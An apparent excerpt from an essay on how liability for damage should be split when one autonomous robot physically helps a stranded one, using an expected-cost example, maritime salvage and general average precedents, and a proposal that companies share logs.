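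Physical help puts more money at risk. Suppose pushing a stranded robot out of a gutter would save its owner $50 and cost the helper's owner $4 for a late delivery, with a 5% chance of $600 in damage. The expected damage is $30, so the two owners together can expect to gain $16. But if the helper's owner has to pay for any damage, it expects to lose $34 and should program its robot to drive past. If the stranded robot's owner pays for the damage instead, it expects to gain $20 and can compensate the helper's owner for the $4.

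Protecting a helping robot's owner from all liability would give the owner too little reason to make sure the robot pushes gently. The owner should still pay for damage caused by carelessness, such as pushing at full speed or continuing after the other robot has started to tip.

Maritime law offers two precedents. Under the law of salvage, a volunteer who saves a ship or cargo from danger can claim a reward, usually only if the rescue succeeds. Robot companies could adopt a similar rule for stranded machines. Under the principle of general average, when a captain sacrifices some cargo to save the voyage, the owners of the ship and all the cargo share the loss. This would suit the case of the scraped car, since Waymo and Zoox both had an interest in clearing the street.

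Companies could agree on such terms in advance, or a city could require them for a permit. The terms would also have to make both companies hand over their logs from the minute before the damage, because each company keeps its own logs and has little reason to volunteer an unfavourable one.
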